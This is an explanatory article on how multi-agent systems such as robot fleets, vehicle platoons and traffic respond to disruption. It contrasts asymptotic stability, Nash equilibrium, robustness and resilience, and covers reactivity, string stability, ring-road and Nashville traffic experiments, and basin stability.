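# Robustness of multi-agent systems to disruption, and the limits of stability and equilibrium

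## What do stability, equilibrium, robustness and resilience each promise?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share a task or an environment, each of which senses, decides and acts partly on its own. The agents can be robots on a factory floor, cars in a convoy, servers that hold copies of the same data, or programs that learned to play a game as a team. They can also be large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, that exchange messages while working on one job. A group can do things that no single agent can, but it can also fail in new ways, because one agent's mistakes change the conditions the others have to deal with.

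Designers mostly use four ideas to predict whether a group of agents will keep working when something goes wrong. Asymptotic stability comes from control theory, the Nash equilibrium from game theory, and robustness from engineering in general. Resilience became a technical term in ecology in the 1970s and has since spread to robotics, transport and health. Each idea provides a narrower guarantee than the everyday meaning of its name suggests.

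### Four robots on one floor

Four warehouse robots might carry shelves between a storage area and a packing station along shared aisles. *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems by Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), uses a warehouse team as an example of coordination. In its example, the number of boxes the team moves per hour grows in proportion to the number of robots, as long as the robots coordinate.

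The state of the floor is the set of numbers needed to predict what happens next: each robot's position, speed, load and battery charge. A disturbance is anything that pushes the state away from where it would otherwise be. For example, a wheel slips, or a robot brakes for a dropped carton and arrives two seconds late. A disruption is a disturbance large or unusual enough to degrade what the group does together. For example, a robot breaks down across the main aisle and the other three queue behind it, or the wireless network goes down and all four lose their instructions at once.

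### Stability and the speed of return

In the study of systems that change over time, an equilibrium is a state that stays put unless something pushes it. Suppose that each robot follows a timetable, and let x be the distance, in metres, by which one robot trails its scheduled position. A simple controller makes the robot hurry in proportion to its lag. The lag then obeys

dx/dt = −kx

The left side is the rate at which the lag changes, and k is a positive number that measures how hard the controller corrects. At x = 0 the right side is zero, so a robot on schedule stays on schedule. That is the equilibrium. A robot that starts with a lag of x₀ has, t seconds later, a lag of

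x(t) = x₀e^(−kt)

With k = 0.5 per second, a lag of 2 metres shrinks to 74 centimetres after two seconds and to little more than one centimetre after ten.

Asymptotic stability is the general form of this behaviour. *Notions of Stability*, a LibreTexts chapter from an MIT course text, defines it by two conditions. The system must stay within any chosen distance of the equilibrium, provided that it starts close enough, and it must converge to the equilibrium over time from every starting point within some range. The second condition does not imply the first. In the chapter's example, a point moves round a circle in one direction and slows to a halt at one spot. After a small nudge backwards it drifts back to the spot, but after even a tiny nudge forwards it travels round the whole circle before it arrives. The equilibrium is unstable, even though the point always converges to it, because no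 forward nudge is small enough to keep the point nearby.

The number k is the return rate. The time that a lag takes to shrink to a fraction f of its first size is

T = (1/k) ln(1/f)

which for k = 0.5 and f = 1% comes to 9.2 seconds. The initial lag x₀ has dropped out of the formula. A robot 2 centimetres behind and a robot 20 metres behind both need 9.2 seconds, which ought to make anyone who has watched a real robot suspicious. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, remark that a linear system of this sort "cannot fail us or surprise us".

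Real fleets have many variables, and one robot's lag affects another's when they queue. A disturbance is then a mixture of patterns, or modes, each of which fades at its own speed, and the slowest sets the return rate. To check stability, analysts commonly replace the true equations with their linear approximation at the equilibrium and verify that every mode decays. *Ecological and Lyapunov Stability* (Justus, 2008), a philosopher's critique of how ecologists use this method, objects that the result holds only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the equilibrium, while real disturbances have a finite size. This slightly overstates the problem, because the result does hold in a neighbourhood of some positive size, but the test does not show how large that neighbourhood is. Another method can estimate its size using an energy-like quantity that falls along every path, but there is no general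 recipe for finding such a quantity.

Justus also objects that stability theory covers changes to a system's variables but not to its parameters, and this is harder to answer. In nature, as the ecologist Robert May put it, disturbances do not come from "the stroke of a mathematician's pen". A wet floor or worn tyres, for example, change the parameter k itself. Justus cites predator-prey models that return to equilibrium from any starting point, as long as the species' effects on one another cancel out exactly. If those effects are slightly out of balance, the return is no longer guaranteed and the model community may become unstable.

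Asymptotic stability also sets no time limit on recovery. A fleet with k = 0.0001 per second is asymptotically stable but needs almost thirteen hours to work off 99% of a lag. Systems with stable equilibria can also respond dramatically to a push before they settle, as Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008) point out in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations*.

### Equilibrium between players

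Equilibrium has a different meaning in game theory. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) studied games in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's strategies. An equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose at random between options.

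One of the paper's small examples can be set in the warehouse. Two robots can lift a long rack only together, and each can drive to the rack or stay parked. Each earns 1 if both drive there and 0 otherwise. Both driving is a Nash equilibrium, since either robot would lose by staying away. Both staying parked is also a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that drives to the rack alone still earns 0. Nash labelled this second equilibrium an example of instability. It is unstable because a parked robot loses nothing by driving to the rack, and once it is there, the other robot does better by joining it.

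A Nash equilibrium can be worthless to everyone in it. Its definition also contains no equation of motion, so it gives no rate at which a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Nash's theory assumes "the absence of coalitions", meaning that each player acts alone, without collaborating or communicating with the others. The definition covers only one player's deliberate change of strategy, so it doesn't cover events such as a robot's battery failing.

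### Robustness over a stated set

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness in terms of a system, a property of that system, a set of perturbations, and a measure of how little the property changes under them. The word has no definite meaning unless the designer specifies all four. For the warehouse, the system might be the four robots with their traffic software, and the property a rate of at least 100 boxes an hour. The perturbations might be position errors of up to 5 centimetres and the loss of any one robot. If the rate stays at or above 100 throughout, the fleet is robust in this respect.

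A robust system can be fragile to disturbances outside the set it is robust to. Alderson and Doyle recall the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two flight computers so that one could take over from the other. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the backup and then, moments later, the main computer. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that this phase of the flight did not need. The backup protected the rocket against the failure of a single computer, but not against a fault that both shared. Fleets of identical robots have much the same weakness, since they usually run the same program.

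### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience has had two incompatible technical meanings for decades, and both are still used in work on robots and software. In 1991 the ecologist Stuart Pimm defined it as how fast a variable returns to equilibrium after a displacement, and proposed estimating it by the time the displacement takes to shrink to a set fraction of its initial size. In the warehouse, this measure is the 9.2 seconds, or equivalently k.

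Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships between its parts. He used *stability* for the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and considered a system more stable if it returned faster and fluctuated less. Pimm later used "resilience" for roughly what Holling had called stability.

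A small change to the robot's equation separates the two. Suppose the robot keeps its place by watching the robot ahead, and beyond a lag of a metres it loses sight of it and falls further and further behind. One equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/a²)

If k stays at 0.5 and a is 5 metres, a robot that slips back by 1 metre makes up 99% of the loss in about nine seconds, much as before. One that slips back by 4.99 metres needs nearly fifteen seconds, and one that slips back by 5.01 metres never returns. A second fleet with the same k but an a of only half a metre is just as resilient by Pimm's measure. By Holling's measure, the first fleet is more resilient because it can absorb a push ten times as large. Ludwig and colleagues analyse an equation of this type in an appendix, *Return times and resilience*, and conclude that slow recovery can be a warning in both senses. In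 Pimm's sense, it means that correction near the equilibrium is weak. In Holling's, it means that the push came close to the boundary of the basin of attraction, beyond which the system does not recover.

Holling's examples were insects and fish. One was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on fir trees in eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. After a run of dry years in a mature forest, the budworm multiplies beyond the control of its predators and kills the mature fir. Spruce and birch then recover, and young fir grows up for the next cycle. These fluctuations make the community very unstable, but Holling argued that they are also why it has lasted for centuries.

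The lake trout of Lake Michigan, by contrast, yielded a steady catch of around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. The catch then rose for four years, but by the 1950s the trout had nearly vanished. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had reached the lake through a canal and was still scarce at the time. In Holling's reading, decades of heavy fishing had used up the population's capacity to absorb another loss, even while the catch figures looked healthy.

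Holling bases his case against equilibrium thinking on such histories. He calls an equilibrium-centred view "essentially static" and argues that natural systems are likely to be in transition all the time, whether or not people interfere with them. Equilibrium analysis describes what happens after disturbances stop, which they rarely do in an ecosystem. The same goes for a warehouse where a robot needs nine seconds to recover from a bump and something bumps it every three.

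The return rate is still of some use when disturbances repeat. In the linear model with k = 0.5, equal pushes in the same direction every three seconds never build up to more than 1.3 times the size of a single push. The linear model omits the limit a, and under constant bombardment it matters how close the pushes bring the robots to that limit. A single push of 4 metres would be harmless, but on the linear estimate, repeated pushes of that size would carry a robot past the limit of 5 metres.

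The evidence for the ecological claim is only suggestive. Holling admitted that the cases were a biased sample, that there were no controls for the lakes polluted by nutrients, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. The Great Lakes suffered several disturbances at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The best single case is probably the herring of Lake Erie, which collapsed in the early 1920s, before the worst deterioration of the water, and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling also granted that the equilibrium view suits a device built for a narrow range of predictable conditions. Whether it suits a group of agents therefore depends largely on whether the group is more like such a device or more like a lake. Four robots in a sealed hall are more like the device, but the same robots working among forklifts and hurried people are more like the lake.

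Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, later gave two meanings of resilience separate names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium, together with the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before different variables and processes start to control its behaviour. Holling traced the difference to whether one assumes that the system has a single stable state or several. If there is only one, return time is the only sensible thing to measure.

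Neither quantity is good in itself. *Quantifying resilience*, a US Geological Survey page, gives the example of reefs overgrown by algae, which may withstand every attempt to restore them. A gridlocked warehouse can be resilient in the same way, staying gridlocked despite attempts to clear it.

### Resilience in groups of robots

Robots can replan, and Prorok and colleagues build their definition of resilience on that ability. They define a resilient multi-robot system as one that can withstand or overcome unexpected adverse conditions and disturbances that its designers did not model. The whole system transforms, for example by reconfiguring, adapting or growing, to preserve "the existence of functionality" or keep the gaps in it short. Robustness, by contrast, is the ability to withstand adverse conditions without any structural change.

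When a broken robot blocks the main aisle of a warehouse, a robust fleet uses a passing lane that the designers included for this purpose. A resilient fleet with no passing lane might split into two pairs, one on each side of the obstacle, and hand shelves across. It may move fewer boxes than before, but it keeps working. Prorok and colleagues openly borrow Holling's contrast between efficiency of function and existence of function, and they concede that few measures exist to quantify it.

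Their definition combines a kind of disturbance, a means of response and a goal, which makes some cases hard to classify. For example, a fleet that survives an unforeseen shock simply because it had spare robots has overcome the unexpected without transforming itself, and it is unclear whether the definition covers it.

Later authors have not agreed on how the terms relate, and some treat robustness as part of resilience. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) lists robustness as one of four capabilities that make up resilience, along with adaptability, survivability and recoverability. By its definitions, a network is robust if redundant links carry the traffic when a base station fails, and adaptable if it reroutes traffic afterwards to restore coverage. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, likewise adopts a definition of resilience that covers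 withstanding, adapting to and recovering from a disruption.

Other papers contrast robustness with resilience. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares humans with language models, treats robustness as only resisting change, without reorganising. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, calls agents robust if they perform well under constant uncertainty and resilient if they recover from a bad starting state. Its definition of resilience doesn't require agents to reorganise.

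Papers also disagree on what a system must recover to count as resilient. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares the group's collective well-being with that in a run without disruption. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires every agent to act optimally again within a maximum time and to keep doing so for a minimum time. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) counts the extra work an agent does to return to acceptable execution. Two teams of agents could rank in opposite order on these scales, so readers need a paper's definition to know what "resilient" in its title means.

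From here on, *robustness* means keeping performance acceptable under a stated set of disturbances, without reorganising. *Resilience* means regaining function after a disruption, including one that nobody planned for, by reorganising if necessary. Pimm's quantity is called the return rate, and Holling's capacity to absorb a push is called the size of the basin of attraction. The four notions compare as follows.

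| Notion | Disturbances it assumes | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | Small, one-off changes to the state, while the system's parameters stay the same | The state remains near the equilibrium and in the end returns to it | How far a given push grows on the way back; what a large shock does; what happens when agents fail together and the equations themselves change; how long recovery takes, unless someone also works out the return rate |
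| Nash equilibrium | One player's change of strategy, while all others keep theirs | That player gains nothing by the change | Several players who change or break down together; large shocks that alter the game; whether the group returns after a departure, by what path and how soon; whether the outcome was any good to begin with |
| Robustness | A set that the designer states in advance | A named property stays within stated limits across the whole set, without reorganisation | Shocks and joint failures outside the set; the path back and the time to recover once the property has failed |
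| Resilience | Disruptions, including unplanned ones | The group regains its function, if need be in a new arrangement | How large a shock is too large, how many agents may fail together, how far performance drops on the way and how long recovery takes, unless the claim puts numbers on them |

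## Can a group that always returns to equilibrium fail on the way back?

Yes, even a group of two robots can. Asymptotic stability guarantees that the robots eventually return to equilibrium, but one that swings wide on the way can still hit the shelving.

### A push that grows before it fades

Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances, in metres, by which two warehouse robots stray from their planned positions. Robot 1 takes its cue from robot 2, while robot 2 ignores robot 1:

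dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −2x₂

On its own, robot 1 corrects its error at a rate of 1 per second and robot 2 at a rate of 2 per second. But robot 1 overreacts to robot 2, gaining ten metres of error per second for every metre of robot 2's error.

Now somebody bumps robot 2 by one metre while robot 1 is exactly in place. From then on

x₂ = e^(−2t)

x₁ = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t))

Both expressions go to zero. The two modes decay at rates of 1 and 2 per second, so the return rate is 1 per second and the pair is asymptotically stable. But robot 1 first moves away from its position. Its error peaks when e^(−t) = 2e^(−2t), at t = ln 2, or about 0.7 seconds, and reaches 10(1/2 − 1/4) = 2.5 metres. If the shelving stands two metres from the robot's path, the robot hits it. Recovery is also slower than the return rate suggests. A single robot with the same return rate would reduce a one-metre error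 to a centimetre in 4.6 seconds, but robot 1 takes 6.9 seconds to get back to within a centimetre.

The growth comes from two large errors that cancel at the start. The state just after the bump is the sum of two patterns. In the slow pattern, only robot 1 is out of place, by ten metres. In the fast pattern, robot 2 is out by one metre and robot 1 by minus ten. Robot 1's two errors cancel at time zero, so it seems to be in place. The fast pattern then dies away first, which leaves the slow error uncancelled. In *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, a comparison of stability measures in ecology, Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015) trace this kind of growth to patterns (eigenvectors of a matrix) that are not at right angles to each other. Here the angle between them is less than six degrees.

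The patterns lie so close together because influence runs only one way. The decay rates do not depend on the coupling, so if it were 1000 instead of 10, they would still be 1 and 2, but the peak would be 250 metres. If the robots influenced each other equally, with a coupling of 10 in both directions, the equilibrium would be unstable and a routine check would catch it. In a symmetric system, a displacement can grow only if the equilibrium is unstable. Influence that runs both ways can cause the same trouble if it is lopsided. Arnoldi and colleagues give an example with two species that help each other, one with a strength of 2.5 and the other with 0.1. The return rate is 0.5, yet some displacements first grow at a rate of 0.3.

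### Reactivity

Neubert and Caswell introduced a measure of this initial growth in 1997. They called it reactivity: the fastest rate, relative to its size, at which any small push can begin to grow. Verdy and Caswell (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, set out the calculation. Write the system as dx/dt = Ax, and measure the distance from equilibrium as √(x₁² + x₂²). Only the symmetric part of the matrix, H = (A + Aᵀ)/2, affects how that distance changes from one instant to the next. The rest of A merely turns the state around the equilibrium. Reactivity is therefore the largest eigenvalue of H. For the two robots,

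A = [−1, 10; 0, −2]

H = [−1, 5; 5, −2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues of H are −1.5 ± √25.25, and the larger one is about 3.5. A positive value means that some push grows before it fades, and 3.5 per second is the fastest start that any push can make.

This number describes only the first instant. The push whose effect grows fastest at first displaces both robots by similar amounts in the same direction. When only robot 2 is bumped, the overall distance shrinks for the first fiftieth of a second before it grows. To describe the whole course, Verdy and Caswell use the amplification envelope, which gives the largest growth that any push could have produced by each moment afterward. For the two robots, it peaks at about 2.6. In one of their predator-prey models, the envelope peaks at time 5.7, and the push that produces this peak changes only the number of predators.

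Reactivity also depends on units, so it is easy to misuse. Measuring robot 1's error in tens of metres reduces the coupling from 10 to 1 and makes the reactivity negative, though nothing about the robots has changed. Verdy and Caswell address this by weighting each variable. For robots, it would make sense to divide each robot's error by its clearance, so that a value of 1 always means a collision.

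Verdy and Caswell report that reactivity is common in predator-prey models and tends to increase with the number of species. The two robots also fare badly under a constant disturbance. Suppose a sloping floor constantly pushes robot 2 off course at one metre per second. Robot 2 settles half a metre out of place, and robot 1 settles five metres out. Two uncoupled robots with the same return rate would each stay within a metre. Arnoldi and colleagues compared the return rate with reactivity and with two measures of the response to constant disturbances. The return rate always gave the highest estimate of stability, in some systems by orders of magnitude.

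### A line of cars

Influence in a line of traffic is also close to one-way, because drivers react mostly to the car in front. If each car settles behind a leader that holds a steady speed, the whole line is asymptotically stable, however long it is. As with the robots, the line's decay rates are those of the individual cars.

Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes down a line of cars depends on the gain. If one car's speed rises and falls by 1 km/h in a regular rhythm, and the speed of the car behind rises and falls by 1.05 km/h, the gain at that rhythm is 1.05. A line is string stable if the gain from each car to the next is at most 1 at every rhythm. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues' *Data-driven Analysis for Disturbance Amplification in Car-following Behavior of Automated Vehicles* uses this criterion.

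Even a gain of 1.05 per car multiplies a wobble in the leader's speed by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, after 50 cars. If the leader's speed varies by 2 km/h, the last car's varies by 23 km/h, which is enough to stop it in slow traffic. Each of the 50 cars is stable and would settle down if the leader stopped wobbling. With a gain of 0.95, the last car would get only 8% of the original wobble. Errors can also build up when one language model hands its work to the next, although the gain is much harder to define there.

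*String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (Besselink and Johansson, 2017) formally defines string stability in the style of ordinary stability. For any limit on the errors, there must be a size of starting error that keeps every car within the limit, and the same size must work for a line of any length. Ordinary stability lacks that last requirement. With a gain of 1.05, a wobble of 0.09 km/h at the front would keep a line of 50 cars within 1 km/h. A line of 200 would need a wobble below 0.0001 km/h, which no driver or machine could manage.

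Cars on sale today do amplify disturbances. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed, or a set gap when there is a car in front. Manufacturers do not publish their algorithms, so Zhou and colleagues estimated the gain at each frequency from recorded speeds of leading and following cars. All the vehicles they tested tended to amplify disturbances, especially slow ones with cycles longer than two seconds. The gain also varied with how the leading car drove, so a fixed value such as 1.05 is a simplification.

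### What spacing rules and shared data change

The gain depends heavily on the distance each car tries to keep. The simplest rule is a constant distance, say ten metres. If every car followed it perfectly, they would all change speed at the same moment, and a disturbance would travel down the line at full strength. Besselink and Johansson cite a proof that under this rule no linear controller that measures only the car ahead can do better.

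The usual alternative is a constant time headway, in which the gap grows with speed. A car at speed v keeps a distance of d + hv, where h is a time such as 1.5 seconds. Each car's position is then a smoothed copy of the position of the car ahead. For a wobble of angular frequency ω, the gain of a car that follows the rule perfectly is

1/√(1 + h²ω²)

With h = 1.5 seconds and one wobble every ten seconds, the gain is 0.73, and after ten cars only 4% of the wobble is left. However, at 90 km/h the headway adds 37.5 metres to every gap, whereas lorries drive in close groups to reduce air drag and save fuel. Real cars also do not follow the rule perfectly. The cruise control in the cars of the Nashville experiment described below offers gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. In theory, rules of this kind should damp disturbances, but commercial systems amplify them, probably because their sensors,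 software and engines respond late.

Both rules also work poorly on hills. When the leader of a group of lorries slows on a climb, a follower may have to climb the same slope faster to keep its prescribed distance, and its engine may not be strong enough. Besselink and Johansson propose that each vehicle instead follow the path of the one ahead with a fixed delay, so that they all pass each point on the road at the same speed.

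Sharing data can make even nearly constant distances workable. In a companion paper, *String stability for cascaded systems subject to disturbances* (2017), Besselink and Johansson have each vehicle correct a weighted mix of the errors in its distance from the vehicle ahead and its distance from the leader, plus a term for its speed. They prove that any weight above zero on the leader makes the line string stable if each vehicle tracks its mixed target well enough. Their simulation of 50 vehicles, all disturbed, uses a weight of only 0.1. The leader's position reaches each vehicle directly, without picking up errors from the vehicles in between. But the guarantee depends on a radio link, which all the vehicles can lose at once.

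String stability has several versions. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (Monteil, Russo and Shorten, 2018) distinguishes a version that limits the total energy of a disturbance from one that limits its peak. The gain test checks the energy version, which is easier to compute. Only the peak version bears directly on collisions, because cars collide when the error at some moment exceeds the gap, whatever the total energy.

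### Waves on a ring road

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues showed that ordinary drivers can produce a traffic jam with no external cause. They had about 20 cars follow one another round a single-lane ring with no junctions. The cars started evenly spaced, but a stop-and-go wave formed and travelled backwards through the traffic.

On an open road, a disturbance passes each car once and the car can then recover, but on a ring road the disturbance comes round again. If 21 cars each amplify a disturbance of the right frequency by 5%, it is 2.8 times as large after one lap. String instability then becomes ordinary instability, and the disturbance grows until cars come to a halt.

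In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017; journal version 2018), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the set-up on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. One car could switch to automatic speed control while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. A camera in the centre tracked every car, and on-board loggers recorded fuel use.

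The automated car held a steady speed close to the traffic's average and slowed only for safety. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead accelerated and shrank when that car braked, so the drivers behind saw only a steady speed. One car that strongly damps a wobble can offset many that weakly amplify it. Twenty cars with a gain of 1.05 together multiply a wobble by 2.65, and adding one car with a gain of 0.3 lowers the total for the lap to 0.8.

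Stern and colleagues ran three experiments, and in each they compared the first period with waves to the best period under control:

| Run | Who held the steady speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 21 cars | Software, at a speed set from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1827 → 2085 |
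| B, 21 cars | A trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1828 → 2008 |
| C, 22 cars | Software, at its own recent average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1755 → 1711 |

Picking the best period makes the results look better, and there were only three runs of seven to ten minutes, but the pattern within run A is hard to explain without the controller. The wave appeared after 79 seconds. It shrank when the automated car began targeting 6.5 m/s at 126 seconds, and it almost disappeared at 7.5 m/s. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could go, a wave came back. It faded at 7.5 m/s and returned again after the human driver took over. Run B shows that the damping comes from the driving style and does not need a computer.

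The remedy is also fragile, because a speed just half a metre per second too high brought back a wave. In run A, a person outside the car chose the speed. In run C, the software set its own target speed from the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and damped the wave less well.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group of universities and carmakers tested the idea in rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. More than 150 hired drivers took turns driving 100 cars in loops along a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras tracked every vehicle. A central program sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. Its commercial traffic data were about three minutes old, so it combined them with reports that the test cars sent every second. Software in each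 car turned the target speed into a driving decision. In 97 of the cars, this software was trained by trial and error in simulation, and it controlled the car by electronically pressing the factory cruise control buttons.

One automated car has much less effect on a wave on a motorway than on a ring, because the wave passes it only once and dozens of human drivers may follow before the next automated car. According to Vanderbilt University's announcement, *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, a single car could influence up to 20 others. If 50 drivers, each with a gain of 1.05, separate two automated cars, each automated car needs a gain below 0.09 to stop the wave from growing.

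The hundred cars did not smooth out all the waves, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to. The controllers were active only 38% of the time on 16 November but 78% the next day, because drivers had grown more comfortable with the system and traffic information reached the cars more reliably. On the first day, a patch of high fuel use coincided with a cluster of cars whose controllers were all off, and there was no comparable patch on the second day. Lee and colleagues also followed one wave that shrank as two active cars met it, grew as four inactive cars drove through it, and shrank again at the next active cars.

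These observations fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Traffic differs from day to day, and the researchers did not switch the controllers on and off at random. Some drivers may have turned the system off because the traffic was already bad, in which case the inactive controllers were a result of the wave, not its cause.

In the same test, a single automated car in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles, as Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023; journal version January 2025). This extends the ring result to real traffic, though only to one lane and one episode.

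The newest study of the same road, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much smoother driving could reduce emissions. It used nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data to reconstruct the paths of vehicles through the waves. For each path, it computed the smoothest one with the same start, end and travel time that never fell more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind the original. The smoother driving would have cut carbon dioxide from passenger cars by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and the potential cut for trucks was about twice as large. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the calculation uses information about the whole journey that a real car would not have in advance.

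Ji and colleagues also explain why earlier estimates range from 2% to 40%. The ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway, and all at speeds below 30 miles per hour. Most studies also set no limit on the gap that a smoothing car may open, which can reach 0.2 miles. In earlier field tests, drivers tailgated the car that left such a gap or cut into the gap, taking away the space that would have absorbed the wave.

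### The tools control theory already has

A control engineer could reply that all this attacks a straw man, since nobody who designs a platoon stops at eigenvalues. The standard tool is input-to-state stability, which bounds the response to disturbances that keep coming as well as to a single push. For car i in a line, Besselink and Johansson write it in essentially this form:

error of car i at time t ≤ β(its initial error, t) + γ(largest error of the car ahead) + σ(largest outside disturbance)

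The function β describes how the car's own initial error fades with time. It may exceed the initial error at first, so the definition allows the error to grow temporarily but limits that growth. The functions γ and σ convert the size of inputs from the car ahead, or from wind and slopes, into the size of the response.

Besselink and Johansson prove that if γ multiplies its input by no more than some fixed number below 1, the whole line is string stable, whatever its length and even if every car is disturbed. With a factor g, a car gets its own disturbance, plus g times that of the car ahead, plus g² times that of the next car ahead, and so on. This geometric series adds up to at most 1/(1 − g) times the largest single disturbance. The two robots from the start of this section fail the test, because if robot 2 stays one metre out, robot 1 ends up ten metres out, a factor of 10.

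Engineers can compute bounds on the errors that occur during the return to equilibrium, and by the standards of the field a stability proof without them is incomplete. But the bounds can be too loose to be useful. With g = 0.95, the series 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 20, so if each car contributes 20 centimetres, the bound allows errors of up to four metres. It does not rule out a collision between cars driving three metres apart, even though the line is string stable.

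The theorem also assumes a known model of each car, and Besselink and Johansson take all cars to be identical. Monteil and colleagues extend the approach to mixed fleets and to cars that also react to the car behind. Neither method can certify the human drivers between these cars, or commercial cruise controls whose algorithms are secret. Outsiders can only estimate the gain of such a system from recordings, and the gain may change with the traffic.

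Finally, the theorem covers only disturbances that enter the model as inputs below a stated size, such as a gust of wind. It does not cover a failed brake, which changes the car's equations. In the general version, the starting errors and the errors of the car ahead must also stay below a fixed limit. A driver who cuts in can push the errors past that limit in a second, and then the theorem does not even guarantee that the line returns to equilibrium.

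## What happens when a shock is too large for the system to return?

The system settles into a different state and often stays there after the cause of the shock is gone. For example, gridlocked warehouse robots stay stuck even after someone removes the carton that started the jam, because each robot is waiting for another to move.

### Two systems with the same return rate

Let x measure how far a system is from working order, with 0 for normal operation and 10 for complete failure. Below a threshold b the system recovers, and above it the system slides to failure:

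dx/dt = −x, if x is below b

dx/dt = 10 − x, if x is above b

The basin of attraction of the working state consists of all values of x below the threshold b. The system therefore recovers from a shock of size 1 if b = 5 but not if b = 0.5. As with the two fleets of robots compared earlier, the return rate near normal operation is the same in both cases, here 1, and it stays the same whatever the value of b.

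The failed state at x = 10 is also an equilibrium with a return rate of 1. Ecologists say a system has alternative stable states if it can settle in more than one state under the same conditions. The threshold b also determines how hard the failed system is to repair, because someone has to push it back below b. That takes a push of more than 5 in the first case and more than 9.5 in the second, so the system that fails more easily is also harder to repair.

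Small disturbances do not reveal this difference, since a shock of 0.4 fades identically in both systems. The robot that lost sight of its neighbour in the first section was easier to diagnose because its recovery slowed near the edge of the basin. Here the rule changes abruptly at b, so recovery does not slow.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, give a more realistic example, a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees draw water from deep in the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. In a dry region, forest therefore keeps itself alive only if it covers more than some critical share of the land. Above that share, the cover C follows

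dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − mC

where r is the growth rate and m the death rate. Below it, the growth term disappears and the forest dies. The forest's equilibrium is 1 − m/r and its return rate is r − m, and neither formula contains the critical share. With r = 1 and m = 0.2, forest covers 80% of the land and the return rate is 0.8. If the critical share is 30%, the forest grows back after loggers clear half of it. If a drier climate has raised the critical share to 50%, the same clearing turns the area into savanna, although the return rate is still 0.8.

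Ecologists have proposed slower recovery as an early warning of collapse, but Menck and colleagues conclude that this warning can be absent. Their model has a sharp threshold built in, and a system whose rules change smoothly may well recover more slowly before it collapses. Even so, a steady recovery rate doesn't prove that the basin has kept its size.

Basins often shrink because of a slow background change. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to loading a raft. The people on board can move about to some extent without tipping it, but each added weight leaves them less room to move, until the raft flips, which can happen long before the load would have sunk it. Undoing the last change may not undo the damage. For example, phosphate can turn a clear lake with plenty of game fish into one full of algae, and cutting the phosphate back does not always restore it. This dependence on the path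 taken is called hysteresis. Ludwig and colleagues also suggest building the raft from loosely coupled sections, so that a strong push flips one section and leaves the others afloat. For the warehouse, this would mean separate zones, so that gridlock in one doesn't stop the rest.

### Counting the shocks that return

The toy system has one variable and a known threshold, but a group of agents may have hundreds of variables. The boundary of its basin can then be too complicated to write down. Menck and colleagues therefore estimate only the basin's volume, with a measure they call basin stability. They draw random shocks from a chosen range, simulate what happens after each, and calculate the share from which the system returns.

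The standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the true share and N is the number of shocks. With 500 shocks it is at most 0.022. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that this error does not depend on the number of variables, because each simulation has only two possible outcomes.

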